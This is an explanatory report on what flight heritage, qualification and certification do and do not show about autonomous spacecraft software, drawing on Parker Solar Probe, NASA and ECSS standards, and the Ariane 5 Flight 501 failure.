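# Flight heritage and the evidence needed to trust autonomous spacecraft software

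## What autonomous flight software does and why its record matters

Flight software runs on a spacecraft's own computers and commands its equipment. Some of it makes choices that people on the ground would otherwise make, such as when to turn, which backup unit to switch on, and whether to drop a plan and wait for help. Mission managers have to decide before launch how far to trust those choices. They often ask for flight heritage, a history of use in space offered as evidence that a product will work on a later mission. The idea is fairly clear for a valve or a battery but less clear for software, especially software that makes decisions.

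Autonomous flight software keeps the heat shield of NASA's Parker Solar Probe pointed at the Sun. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) designed and built the spacecraft, which launched in August 2018 and has since flown repeatedly through the Sun's outer atmosphere behind a shield about 2.4 metres across. According to NASA's *Traveling to the Sun*, the sunward face of the shield reaches about 1,400 °C while the body just behind it stays near 30 °C. The shield protects the spacecraft only while it faces the Sun. Drayer Andrade wrote that an error of one or two degrees can destroy the spacecraft in *Aiming Parker Solar Probe at the Sun with Simulink GNC Software*, an article from the company whose tools APL used to build the control software.

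The control software runs in a loop. Star trackers, which are cameras that recognise star patterns, supply the craft's orientation (its attitude), and gyroscopes supply its rate of turn. The software uses these readings to estimate where the craft is pointing, and uses a stored model of the orbit and the onboard clock to work out where it should be pointing. It then corrects the difference by commanding reaction wheels, heavy spinning wheels that turn the spacecraft one way when they accelerate the other way. Thrusters fire when the wheels have built up too much momentum. Robin Vaughan, then the mission's lead engineer for guidance and control, presented this design in Kubota's *Fault Management Peer Review* (2013), when the mission was still called Solar Probe Plus.

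A second layer handles faults. Once a second, a program called the autonomy engine checks a list of rules, each pairing a condition with a stored sequence of commands. In one sample rule from NASA's *SPP Spacecraft Autonomy* (2015), the condition is true when the craft is in its operational mode and its electrical power is below 350 watts. Engineers also set how many seconds a condition must persist before its rule fires, and how many times the rule may fire.

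The critical readings for the heat shield come from solar limb sensors, small detectors along the edge of the shield's shadow. Sunlight on one of them means the craft has begun to tilt. In the 2013 design, the control software first tries to correct the tilt while everything else continues as normal. If the tilt grows past a larger angle, the craft enters a safe mode, a reduced state that protects the vehicle, and folds its solar arrays to a cooler angle to gain time.

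### Onboard autonomy and its levels

Onboard autonomy is flight software that makes a choice people on the ground would otherwise make, so it is useful to describe each piece of software by the choice it makes. On 5 October 2018, two days after Parker Solar Probe passed Venus, its software began tilting the solar arrays out of the sunlight in response to their rising temperature. The software, rather than people on the ground, now chose when to tilt the arrays and how far. According to NASA's *In First for a Spacecraft, Parker Solar Probe Autonomously Manages Heat Load*, no spacecraft had controlled its arrays by temperature in this way before.

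None of this requires machine learning. People wrote all of Parker's rules by hand. *Current and future developments of on-board autonomy in GNC systems at ESA* (Casasco, 2026), presented at a conference, states the distinction as autonomy ≠ AI.

Europe's space agencies and industry share a set of engineering standards called the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS). One of them, *Space segment operability* (2025), defines onboard autonomy as the ability to manage routine or emergency operations for a given period without ground intervention, and divides autonomy in routine operations into four levels. The right-hand column below gives this report's interpretation of the standard.

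| Level | What happens on board | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | People control routine operations in real time; a few stored commands cover safety | Nearly everything, as it arises |
| E2 | The craft carries out a schedule of commands prepared on the ground | What to do and when, in advance |
| E3 | Events trigger operations, and the craft runs stored control procedures | Which response goes with which event |
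| E4 | The craft revises its own mission plan in pursuit of goals | The goals |

One spacecraft can operate at several levels. Parker follows timed command sequences from the ground (E2), but its design also includes a rule that switches on the instruments when the craft comes within a quarter of the Earth–Sun distance (E3). If one processor fails over to another, the autonomy system blocks the timed sequences but keeps that rule, so science can continue without them. An example of E4 is Earth Observing One, a NASA satellite that from 2004 to 2017 ran software able to analyse the satellite's images and change its plan to take more of them. NASA had intended this as a six-month trial, according to *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy* (Chien, 2022).

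Other scales exist, including the six-step one in *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2025), but the ECSS scale is enough here. It measures how much routine decision-making has moved on board, not how dangerous a wrong decision would be, and ECSS covers fault responses under separate requirements. An E4 planner that picks an uninteresting target may lose one picture. A wrong response by Parker to a sunlit sensor could end the mission, even though that response is a simple reaction, far less sophisticated than goal-directed planning.

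### Why these decisions are hard to trust

Light takes about eight minutes to travel from the Sun to Earth. If one of Parker Solar Probe's limb sensors lit up at closest approach, controllers would learn of it eight minutes later, and their correction would take another eight minutes to arrive. The spacecraft can't wait that long. Before launch, an engineer quoted in Johns Hopkins APL's *From Ice to Fire* said, "There's no way to make these adjustments from the ground". After a processor reset, the onboard software must restore control of attitude and array angle within five seconds (Melin, 2019, *Parker Solar Probe Mission*).

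Controllers often cannot even monitor a spacecraft while it is near the Sun. Melin describes a beacon tone that carries two bits of health information in a half-hour listening window. Parker made its 24th close approach on 19 June 2025, and its operators heard on 22 June that all was well, according to NASA's *Parker Solar Probe Completes 24th Close Approach to Sun* (2025).

The Sun is an extreme case of a common problem. Casasco's examples include landings, where the spacecraft moves too fast for a distant controller, and Ramses, a European mission to the asteroid Apophis. After it arrives, Ramses will have one week of checks under ground control. It must then navigate itself, because its manoeuvres will come too close together for people to compute each one.

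Teams also have few chances to practise or try again. Wirzburger (2021), who led Parker's attitude control team, recalled that the system couldn't get a real test until the spacecraft had left the rocket. The team then had one week to prepare and carry out a course correction towards Venus. If they had missed it, the spacecraft might never have got back to its intended path around the Sun.

Nobody can repair a spacecraft after launch. According to a column in SpaceQ, a Canadian space-industry outlet, newcomers must accept that a payload does not come back once it leaves the ground. If a gyroscope fails, it stays broken, so the best the designers can do is include a spare.

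Software can still be changed after launch. Parker's operators can command a planned action, change a parameter or replace the whole program, and Drayer Andrade reported in 2020 that they had updated the software twice since launch. ECSS requires a way to check that new software has arrived intact before anyone enables it, and enough memory to hold at least two complete versions for each processor.

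The ability to update software in flight is a real advantage. An update can improve the next encounter, but it cannot reach the craft in the middle of a five-second emergency. Updates also make it harder to tell which code a flight record describes. ECSS requires that operators be able to patch the working memory alone, and such a patch is lost when the processor reloads its program from permanent storage. After a restart, the craft may be running different code from the code that had been performing well an hour earlier.

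### Hardware records and software records

Reaction wheels of the same model differ slightly because their bearings vary from the factory onwards and wear. From a long record of such wheels, an engineer can estimate how much units vary and how fast they age, and can reasonably apply both figures to the next wheel built. Carrying a spare also helps, since two wheels seldom fail at the same moment for the same reason.

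Software does not wear out, and every copy of a program is identical. Suppose a programmer left too little room for a number, so that a calculation goes wrong whenever a sensor reading exceeds some value. Every copy has this mistake from the day of release, but it may do no harm for ten years while the readings stay low. Once the readings rise, it causes an error on every high one. A backup computer that runs the same program on the same reading will make the same error, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

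Every piece of Parker's attitude-control hardware has a spare, and three processors stay active so that the craft can tolerate the failure of one. But Vaughan's part of Kubota's review also covered cases in which the craft computes the wrong direction to point in because of an expired orbit model, a clock error or a coding error. A second star tracker would not help in those cases, because the craft would still accurately hold the wrong attitude. Vaughan listed careful development and ground testing as protections against coding errors.

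Testing can reveal bugs but can never prove that none remain, as Chien notes. Even the Space Shuttle's heavily checked avionics software had about 0.1 leftover defects per thousand lines of code. The rate was about 0.2 at leading software companies and 1.4 in a broader survey. The autonomy software on Earth Observing One had more than 100,000 lines, so it would have carried about ten defects through its dozen successful years at the Shuttle's rate, and about 140 at the broader survey's rate. These are rough estimates, since nobody counted the defects in that program, but they illustrate how software can have a long good record and still contain dormant faults.

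Software failures can look random even though the fault is always present in the code, because the conditions that trigger it may not occur on every run. Some failures depend on which of two simultaneous tasks finishes first, which can change from run to run. Before the Remote Agent Experiment became the first significant AI software to fly in space in 1999, analysts found several bugs in how its tasks ran concurrently. An anomaly still occurred in flight, within about 48 hours of operation.

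More units and more years of flight strengthen the evidence for hardware almost by themselves. For software, another year in familiar conditions adds rather little, because the strength of the evidence depends on how many different conditions the program has run in. But software does not wear out, so a response that was right ten years ago will be right again if the code and the conditions are truly the same.

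### What people mean by flight heritage

People use "flight heritage" in two senses, one of which is that the software has been to space. The SpaceQ column opens with the founder of a software company who is often asked about heritage and finds the question odd. The founder reasons that the program can run on the ground on the same computer that will host it in orbit, so vacuum and weightlessness should not matter. The founder is largely right about the code. A brief flight shows that the program starts up and works with real equipment after a real launch. That is worth knowing, but it is also what a ground test can imitate best.

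The other meaning of heritage is closer to "it has served a full mission". The column's author defines heritage as a track record of how the product got to space, how it performed and what happened next, and does not think one flight or even a few are enough. The author also includes the people behind the product, who have shown that they can meet deadlines, document their work and answer the phone at three in the morning when the data look strange. Customers have good reason to value this evidence about the supplier, but a reliable supplier can still ship a program with an untested branch.

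Parker had been to space within minutes of launch. It had served its full planned mission only in June 2025, after 24 passes of the Sun, and on 4 September 2026 it made its 29th, according to WHPI's *Parker Solar Probe 29th Perihelion* (2026). Both are true statements about heritage, and a proposal that just says "flight heritage" could mean either. (NASA's formal scale of technology readiness levels draws finer lines.)

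It also matters which part of the software has the history. In 2015, Parker's engineers credited their autonomy engine with over 15 years of heritage and gradual enhancement. The engine evaluates rules that determine what the craft does when a sensor is triggered, and those rules still had to be written for a mission that no earlier craft had flown.

### Verification, validation, operating profile and demand

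Four terms help describe what a record covers. Verification is checking that software meets its specification. Parker's specification allows five seconds to regain control after a processor reset, so an engineer can check this by resetting a processor on a test bench and timing the recovery. Validation is checking that the software does what the mission needs, which here means checking that five seconds is short enough. The design team approached this by simulating how long the craft could drift without control before sunlight reached parts that must stay in shadow.

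Software can pass the first check but fail the second. Chien says that most anomalies on Earth Observing One came from the engineering of the whole system, and few from simple coding errors.

An operating profile describes the situations in which software runs and how often each occurs. Parker's profile is split between close encounters and cruise, when the heat is milder and people can send commands. Melin gives 10 to 11 days for each encounter, on orbits that last between 88 and 168 days. If all 29 encounters lasted that long, they add up to about 300 of the more than 2,900 days since launch, so only about a tenth of the eight-year operating record comes from the conditions that make the mission dangerous.

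A demand is one occasion on which the software must make a decision or perform its function. For the software that guards against tilt, a demand occurs when sunlight falls on a limb sensor and the craft has to turn back. An encounter in which the craft never tilts too far is a success for the mission and for ordinary pointing control, but it includes no such demand and adds nothing to the record of the tilt response. Twenty-nine good passes might therefore include hundreds of these demands or none.

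An engineer therefore needs more than a count of missions or years to rely on that response during the next pass or to reuse the software on another spacecraft. To judge any claim of heritage, the engineer has to work out what a past success implies about the software's next decision.

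## What qualified, certified and flight-proven each mean

Space agencies and their suppliers usually describe a software program's status with one of three terms. Software is *flight-qualified* when tests and analysis have shown that it is ready for its intended mission, and *flight-proven* when it has operated successfully on a real mission. *Certification* is a formal decision by a responsible authority to allow a system's use for a stated purpose. The first two terms describe evidence, while certification grants permission, so software can be certified to carry a crew before it has ever flown.

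| Status | Who decides | On what evidence | For what scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight-qualified | The project's reviewers and, in Europe, its customer | Finished verification and validation, including simulated operations | One design in one intended environment |
| Flight-proven | Reviewers again, once the mission is running | Documented results from the mission | The mission that the software flew |
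| Certified | An authority responsible for preventing a particular harm, such as the death of a crew | A file of tests, hazard analyses and signed risk acceptances | The stated use of one approved version |

### Technology readiness levels 7, 8 and 9

NASA devised its technology readiness levels (TRLs) in the 1970s to choose among new technologies for its missions, according to ECSS's *Technology readiness level (TRL) guidelines* (2017). The scale runs from 1 to 9, and at level 1 researchers have only observed the basic principles. NASA's table of definitions, *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, describes hardware and software in separate columns.

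At level 7, software is a prototype. It has all its key functions and works with the operational equipment, but its developers have removed most, not all, of the bugs and written limited documentation. To reach level 8, they must debug it thoroughly, integrate it fully with the real hardware, complete the manuals and finish verification and validation. They must also demonstrate every function in simulated operational scenarios. Level 9 keeps the conditions on debugging, integration and documentation, and adds a support team and successful operation in the real environment. The evidence required to complete the level changes from documented test performance to documented mission results.

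Software moves from level 8 to level 9 by flying a mission, with no further testing required. NASA sets no minimum number of flights, hours or decisions. Parker's control software has reached level 9 by any reading, after 29 passes of the Sun, but a program that steered one satellite for one uneventful month could reach it too. Level 9 is the top of the scale, so a buyer who sees only "TRL 9" still has to find out how much the software has flown.

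Europe uses an international version of the scale, and ECSS ties the top levels to named reviews. Level 7 requires a successful qualification review, and level 8 requires a review that accepts the complete system for flight. Level 9 requires the product to be in successful service on its assigned mission, in a system that has passed a review of its commissioning, the check-out period after launch. Reusable software reaches level 9 only at a later review of operations in orbit, possibly years after it qualified. That makes the European level 9 somewhat harder to reach, but the length of service is still only "additional information" that assessors may choose to consider.

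Two other European principles matter for autonomy. A product's level applies only to a defined environment, so it can fall when the use changes. A product also can't rank above its least mature part, so a system combining Parker's long-used autonomy engine with new rules written for it could rank no higher than the rules.

A readiness level is also not a clearance to fly. European projects use the levels mainly in their early phases, to decide whether a new technology is mature enough to adopt. Once the preliminary design is complete, they normally stop assessing levels and track the remaining risks in a list of critical items.

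### How NASA scales the work to the consequences

NASA's software engineering rules, NPR 7150.2, address how much damage a failure would do, which readiness levels don't measure. In the current revision, which runs until March 2027, NASA (2022) requires project managers to place every system containing software in one of six classes, A to F.

Only the top three of NASA's software classes can include spacecraft flight software. Class A is software that crewed missions need to operate the vehicle, keep the crew alive or achieve the main objectives. Class B is the equivalent for uncrewed missions. Class C covers software for secondary objectives or a single lesser instrument, and the software of CubeSats and other small satellites. The remaining classes cover engineering tools, design experiments and office systems. If two classes seem to fit, the higher one applies, and NASA's Chief Engineer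 settles disputes.

Parker's pointing software fits the definition of Class B. The same code doing the same job on a CubeSat would fit Class C. NASA's classes reflect what the agency has invested and what it stands to lose, as well as what the software does.

The class determines which requirements apply. For example, an organisation that writes Class A software must hold at least a level 3 rating under CMMI, an industry model for judging how well a team develops software. Class B generally requires level 2. A project can be excused from a requirement only if NASA's designated technical authorities approve in writing and the responsible manager accepts the added risk. If the risk is to human safety, the people who would bear it, or their official representatives, must also formally agree.

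Engineers determine separately whether software is safety-critical by analyzing the system's hazards. Software is safety-critical if it can contribute to a hazard, or if it controls, detects or limits one. NASA requires such software to start in a known safe state and to respond to abnormal conditions in time to prevent harm. No single software event may set off an identified hazard, and an operator must take two independent actions to override a function. These design rules also apply to software critical only to the mission.

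For safety-critical code, NASA adds a demanding test standard called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Every condition in a decision must be shown to change the outcome on its own. Parker's sample rule, which is true when the craft is in its operational mode and its power is below 350 watts, makes a convenient example:

- With both conditions true, the rule should fire.
- With power still low but the craft in another mode, it should not.
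- With the craft back in operational mode but power above 350 watts, it should not.

Comparing the first test with each of the others isolates one condition at a time. Three tests are enough here. A rule that joined ten conditions with "and" would need 11 tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

This standard is good at exposing code that no test has properly exercised. When coverage falls short, NASA recognises four explanations: a missing requirement, a missing test, leftover code, or code meant for another configuration. The project has to explain the shortfall at major reviews. But coverage can't show that 350 watts was the right threshold, because all three tests would still pass if the engineers had chosen the wrong number.

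Projects must also prepare acceptance tests for any data, rules or code that they send to the spacecraft after launch and that affect how the software behaves. NASA advises testing abnormal scenarios as well as normal ones. If an operator changes Parker's threshold in flight, the new threshold therefore needs its own evidence, even if the engine that evaluates it stays the same.

### What independent verification adds

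A developer who misreads a requirement is likely to repeat the mistake in the test, so the faulty code passes. NASA therefore recommends that someone other than the developer design and run the coverage tests on safety-critical code.

Independent verification and validation (IV&V) extends this idea to a whole project by having a separate team examine the requirements, design, code and test results. NASA requires projects to give the team access to the source code and data, respond to the issues it raises and track each one until it is closed. IV&V should suit autonomous software well if the software's faults lie mostly in system engineering, as Chien found on Earth Observing One. An outside reviewer has a fair chance of noticing that two teams have made different assumptions, but less chance of noticing an error about the space environment that everyone shares.

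NASA requires IV&V for every project in Category 1, its top category, for Category 2 projects whose payloads are in the two strictest risk classes, and for any other project that senior managers select. Because the requirement depends on the project rather than the class of its software, a small mission could fly Class B software, or software that makes all its own decisions, without a mandatory independent check. Only the agency's chief of safety and mission assurance can make the final decision to relax the requirement.

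### The European software standards

European projects start from the severity of a failure. The engineering software company Ansys describes four severity categories, from catastrophic to minor or negligible. The software product assurance standard from ECSS (2025) assigns a criticality category from A to D based on this severity and on whether anything else could compensate if the software failed.

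A program that performs a function in the most severe category is category A if nothing can compensate for its failure. It drops to category B if a hardware backup, a second program or an operating procedure could compensate. But a second program that serves as the backup must itself be category A, so the project still has to meet the strictest requirements, but for the backup rather than the first program.

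Autonomy makes this kind of relief harder to get. For many spacecraft functions, the cheapest safeguard is a procedure that people on the ground carry out. If such a function failed near the Sun, Parker would be lost before anyone on Earth could begin the procedure, so its designers would need hardware or more software to compensate.

ECSS applies the same list of requirements to categories A and B, apart from security rules that it scales separately. It drops only a few of these requirements for category C and many more for category D, including the analysis of how the software could fail and the formal testing of individual units. ECSS requires independence only for categories A and B, and only where the project's risks justify the cost. Even then, a customer may accept a separate team from the same organisation.

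If a failure in a minor program could cause a critical one to fail, for instance through shared memory, both must take the higher category unless the designers can separate them.

ECSS lists 11 examples of measures that a supplier might choose for critical software. One is to use designs or methods that have worked in a similar application. Others include formal proof, full inspection of the code and independent testing. A supplier can therefore cite heritage, but has to justify that choice like any other.

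Under the companion engineering standard, ECSS (2025), the data that configure a neural network count as software, so the standards apply to a learned controller, one whose behaviour comes from training and not from hand-written rules. Code from a generative AI tool counts as manually written, so a project can't treat it as the output of a conventional code generator. Running a neural network is largely a fixed series of multiplications and additions, so a few of the usual tests could execute all of that code and still leave most of the network's behaviour unexamined.

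At the software level, ECSS defines validation as confirming that the final product implements its requirements correctly and completely, which is close to what other engineers call verification. A European supplier can therefore truthfully describe a program as validated before anyone has shown that its requirements suit the mission.

In this system, customers approve their suppliers' work. An equipment maker must satisfy the company that builds the spacecraft, and that company must satisfy the agency that ordered it. At each level, the two sides hold a series of reviews, including one for qualification and one for acceptance.

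### Which authorities approve spacecraft software

For a mission without a crew, the agency or company that owns the spacecraft decides, under its own rules, whether the software is good enough to do its job. In the United States, no outside regulator judges whether a science probe will succeed. Other authorities become involved when a failure could hurt someone.

Crewed missions must satisfy a human-rating authority. NASA's *Software Certification in Human-Rated Missions* sets out the evidence in 12 areas, from requirements to flight readiness. The evidence includes full MC/DC results for safety-critical components, fault-injection tests, hazard analyses, independent verification reports, and proof that the version about to fly is the one tested. Each use of AI in the flight software needs approval before deployment. If an AI system displays its confidence in a critical decision, the project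 must show that the confidence level is correct.

The file also lists the known defects remaining in the software, with a justification for each, and includes forms in which the responsible parties accept the remaining risk. Certified software can therefore have known bugs. Certification means that the authority has seen them and decided that the mission can proceed. The list of evidence includes the pedigree of any reused software but not a previous flight.

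Human rating can require autonomy. NASA's *Autonomous Operation* explains a requirement that a crewed system be able to perform, without help from Earth, any function whose loss would be catastrophic. NASA defines "autonomous" as independent of Earth, so a function that astronauts perform would qualify. But the guidance also tells designers to consider a crew that is absent or incapacitated, when only the software could perform the function. It calls for tests covering all normal and abnormal scenarios. No test campaign can cover them all, so in practice approval depends on how well people chose the scenarios.

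Launch authorities protect the public. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches and re-entries in the United States, and the safety office of a launch range controls the conditions for flying from its site. Both are concerned with software that could endanger people or property, such as the system that destroys a rocket when it strays off course. NASA's certification checklist cites the FAA's rule on computing systems alongside NASA's own. Neither the FAA nor a range safety office judges whether a satellite can carry out its mission, so a launch licence is not evidence that a satellite's docking software works.

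### How aviation does it

Civil aviation has a more uniform system. DO-178C, published in 2011 by the US standards body RTCA, sets objectives for developing and checking airborne software. Regulators including the FAA accept it as a way to show that software meets their safety rules. They approve the software only as part of an aircraft, engine or piece of equipment.

DO-178C has five levels, based on the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft. At level A, where the effect could be catastrophic, tests must achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Level B requires tests that take every decision both ways, and level C requires only that tests run every statement. ECSS adapted its own definition of MC/DC from DO-178C.

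Engineers call this development assurance. The manufacturer has to show that its development process was rigorous enough to find and remove errors, and the process must be more rigorous for software whose failure would be more dangerous. The manufacturer doesn't have to demonstrate a failure rate for the software, which would be very hard. Regulators therefore approve a new airliner's software before the aircraft carries paying passengers. Service history can support the case for approval, but the manufacturer must show that the earlier use is relevant.

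Aviation's methods have much in common with those of NASA and ECSS, but its institutions differ more. An aviation regulator is separate from both the manufacturer and the airline, while NASA often writes the rules, pays for the spacecraft and decides whether to fly it, although its technical authorities provide some internal separation. Manufacturers also learn a great deal after approval, because a fleet of identical aircraft soon meets conditions that the test team missed, and they can then correct the software for the whole fleet. Many spacecraft are one of a kind, so they depend almost entirely on the work done before launch.

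### Three hard cases

Software for the first crewed flight of a new capsule must be certified, but it may never have flown. By NASA's definitions, such software is at technology readiness level 8. Its developers have completed their checks and demonstrated every function in simulation, and an authority has accepted the result. This is normal, because nothing new could fly if all software had to be flight-proven first. An uncrewed test flight can supply some of the missing experience. Until then, the case for trusting the software depends on how closely the simulated scenarios match the real flight.

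An experiment can also put software in space before it is qualified. Suppose a university team successfully flies a new attitude controller on a satellite for ten minutes, with the regular software ready to take over. The team can truthfully say that its controller has controlled a spacecraft. But if the documentation is thin and some bugs remain, the controller matches NASA's description of level 7, a prototype demonstrated in its operational environment. Level 9 also requires thorough debugging and complete documentation. On the European ECSS scale, the same controller would rank no higher than 6, because level 7 requires a qualification review and the scale no longer has a level for a prototype demonstrated in space.

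The team would still have had to meet some standard before launch. NASA allows prototypes in Class E, its class for exploring design ideas, but a prototype must move to a higher class before a flight test. The new class depends on how the test will use the prototype. For a ten-minute trial with a backup running, reviewers might reasonably focus on whether the controller could harm the satellite. An operator who wants the controller to run the satellite for five years needs to know whether it will keep working, which the trial was not designed to show.

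The most awkward case is a flown program with a critical branch that has never run. If Parker's power had never dropped below 350 watts in its operational mode, for example, its low-power response would not have run in more than eight years. The program as a whole would still qualify as flight-proven, because NASA's definition of level 9 refers to the successful operation of the system. The European principle about the least mature part does not clearly cover this case, because ECSS applies it to components such as reusable blocks of software, which are much larger than a branch.

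To reach level 8, the developers had to demonstrate the branch in simulation. If it was safety-critical under NASA's current rules, they also had to test each of its conditions. Eight years of flight add only the evidence that the processor, the memory and the surrounding code work in space. An engineer who has to rely on the branch's response should treat it as flight-qualified software inside a flight-proven program, and check the test reports before the flight log.

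## When a flight record carries over to a new mission

A flight log describes one program on one spacecraft. An engineer who wants to use that program again has to reason from the old mission to the new one, and proposals often skip most of the reasoning. Spelled out, the argument from heritage looks like this:

1. The new mission will run the same software.
2. Its operating profile will match the old one.
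3. The old flights exercised the functions that the new mission relies on.
4. If the software had failed, somebody would have noticed and recorded it.
5. Therefore, the new mission can trust the software.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If any is false, the software may still be good, but the earlier flights don't show that it is, and the engineer needs other evidence. Even if all four are true, a short flight record supports only modest confidence.

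### Evidence for each premise

A spacecraft runs a compiled program together with tables of settings, and either can change while the source code stays the same. Comparing source code, as engineers often do, is therefore not enough to decide whether two programs are the same. For this reason, ECSS's *Reuse of existing software* (2011), a handbook for European space projects, recommends that a supplier's record of past use (its "product service history") include the release number, the configuration file and parameters, and the reason for every version upgrade.

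Parker Solar Probe, for example, has flown for eight years on at least three versions of its control software. A team that adopted the latest version could claim all eight years as flight heritage only after showing that the operators' updates had not changed the relevant functions.

Supporting the second premise requires comparing the highest and lowest values that each input and intermediate result reached in flight with the range that simulations predict for the new mission. Showing that both missions are Mars landers or Earth satellites isn't enough. Telemetry can supply the flight values, but only if somebody arranged to send them down. ECSS also counts memory use and processor load as part of the operating environment, and warns that seemingly small changes in use can make a service history less valuable than it first appears. In its guidance on reuse, NASA quotes a safety standard's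 similar warning that differences in configuration or operating constraints can affect reused software in unexpected ways.

For the third premise, ECSS asks suppliers to list every component that has never run in normal operation and to plan extra verification for it. It also asks for the hours of service in each operating mode. An engineer who wanted to reuse Parker's tilt response would also need a log of every time it was needed, showing how far the craft had tilted and how quickly it recovered.

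The fourth premise is hard to check because unnoticed failures are not reported. Some go unnoticed because the system recovers automatically. For example, a watchdog timer restarts a computer when its program hangs, and a minute later everything may look normal. ECSS therefore asks suppliers to count resets and automatic reloads as well as reported anomalies, and to define what they mean by an anomaly. The handbook adds that failure reports are often vague and that sellers of commercial software tend to limit the publication of bad experiences.

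People who reuse software also need to learn of its recorded failures. Lewis and Speece (2010), in *Reuse of Hardware and Software Products*, described seven spacecraft whose flight software descended from a single original. They were writing for the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises the US government on space programmes. After a second generation of spacecraft had adopted the software, the original team discovered that a fault-protection routine could detect a dead task but did nothing to recover from it. The team fixed its own copy, but nobody told two of the second-generation missions. Later missions copied the software from various earlier missions, some with the fix and some without. Two of the seven spacecraft flew without the fix, and one of those nearly lost its mission.

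### Ariane 5 Flight 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket swerved off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after its launch sequence began. The European Space Agency and the French space agency CNES appointed an inquiry board chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions. The board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), attributed the failure to software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

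The software ran inside the inertial reference system, a unit that measures a rocket's attitude and motion with gyroscopes and accelerometers. The unit has its own computer and sends its results to the rocket's main computer, which steers the engine nozzles. Ariane 5 carried two of these units, one active and one on standby. Their design, especially the software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

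Before launch, each unit has to calculate which way is down and which way is north. This alignment works only while the rocket stands still. After lift-off, the calculation counts the rocket's motion as sensor error, so its results are useless.

The designers of earlier Ariane rockets nevertheless let alignment run on into the flight because they worried that a countdown might stop in its last few seconds. A fresh alignment took at least 45 minutes, long enough to miss a short launch window. They kept the function running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, which gave the ground equipment time to take back control. Launch teams used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and didn't need it, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have common software. The board presumed that people thought it unwise to change software that worked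 well.

The alignment function calculated a value called horizontal bias, which depends on the horizontal velocity sensed by the unit. It then converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. The value became too large for the integer 36.7 seconds into the launch sequence, and the conversion failed about ten seconds before the function would have switched itself off.

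The overflow need not have destroyed the rocket, but the unit's specification required it to respond to any software exception by reporting the failure, saving a record of it and shutting down its processor. This is a sensible response to a random hardware fault, because a healthy backup can take over. On Flight 501, neither unit had a hardware fault. Both were running the same program on the same motion, so they failed from a common cause, and the backup shut down about a twentieth of a second before the active unit. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer used as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had never happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the force of the air tore off its boosters.

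Engineers had identified seven variables whose conversion could cause an overflow. To keep the computer's workload below 80 percent, they protected only four and left three unprotected, including horizontal bias. They reasoned that these three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin, which was true of horizontal bias on Ariane 4's trajectory. The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables.

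### Why nobody ran the test

A fairly ordinary ground test would have exposed the fault. Engineers can mount the inertial unit on a turntable to simulate the rocket's rotation and feed it artificial accelerometer signals to simulate acceleration. The supplier tested the unit rigorously under environmental conditions, beyond what Ariane 5 required, but never tested it on an Ariane 5 countdown and trajectory. The project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the supplier had no requirement to test against.

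The second opportunity came at a facility that simulated complete flights with much of the real equipment connected. The original plan included the real inertial units, with simulated signals in place of their sensor readings. In 1992, the project decided to replace the units with software models. It gave four reasons:

- The units were already fully qualified as equipment.
- The electronics that created the test signals weren't precise enough to test the navigation software.
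- Engineers could simulate equipment failures only with a model.
- The units worked in steps of one millisecond, while the simulation worked in steps of six.

The board considered these arguments technically valid but objected that a system test should also show that all the parts work together in their new application. Separate analysis could have provided the precision, and a less precise test with the real units would have been better than a precise test without them. The board also criticised the project's assumption that previous use on Ariane 4 had validated the unit. This assumption was one reason the project skipped the test that would have checked it. After the accident, engineers ran the unit's software on a computer with the trajectory of Flight 501 and reproduced the failure.

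The first of the four premises was very nearly true. The project had even protected it by refusing to remove a function that Ariane 5 didn't need. The second was false because the new trajectory produced values that the old one could not.

The third premise only looked true. The alignment function had run after lift-off on Ariane 4, so a simple checklist of exercised functions would have included it, but no flight had exercised the conversion with a value as large as Ariane 5 would produce. This error had also never triggered the shutdown response in flight, so there was no flight evidence of what would happen when both units stopped for the same reason.

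Nothing suggests that the fourth premise failed. This kind of error had never occurred on Ariane 4, so there was no failure to overlook. Engineers might have learned more from a record of each flight's peak horizontal bias than from a list of successes. The board recommended checking the range of every internal variable and identifying every hidden assumption about the values equipment supplies.

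### Why heritage drops to TRL 5

NASA's rule for reused systems can prevent some of this overconfidence. A system whose architecture and environment have changed is no longer at technology readiness level 9, according to NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, an appendix to the agency's systems engineering handbook. Its level drops to 5, at least at first. Engineers may later raise it to 6 or 7 if analysis shows that the new architecture or environment is close enough to the old one.

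Level 5 means that the technology's basic elements have been tested together in a relevant environment, which is well short of a complete, qualified product. After a drop to this level, a project has to plan and pay for the work of raising it again. NASA notes that projects which fail to recognise this work often give key development steps too little attention. The rule applies to the complete system and then to its parts, and the part with the lowest level limits the level of the whole system, as on the European scale. Parts that have each flown but have never worked together may also receive a lower level as a combined unit.

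Under this rule, Ariane 5's inertial unit would have started again at level 5, because it was flying in a new rocket on a new trajectory. But assessors would first have had to recognise the trajectory as part of the unit's environment. For a mechanical part, "environment" usually means temperature, vibration and radiation, and the unit had passed demanding tests of its physical environment. For software, the environment also includes the sensor readings it receives. NASA acknowledges that a "relevant environment" for one application may not be relevant to another, so the outcome depends on the assessors' judgement.

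### Use as is, or copy and modify

Software seldom moves to a new mission unchanged. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which builds many of the agency's planetary spacecraft, distinguish two ways of inheriting it. In *Evaluating Flight Software Effort Estimation and Reusability Approaches for Planetary Exploration*, Mikaelian, Manglapus and Tuszynski call the first "use as is". The new project takes a component without modification, and later fixes to the original reach every project that uses it. In the second approach, "clone and own", the project copies a component and changes the copy to suit its needs. The copy then has its own history and does not automatically receive fixes made to the original. The seven related spacecraft that Lewis and Speece described had this problem.

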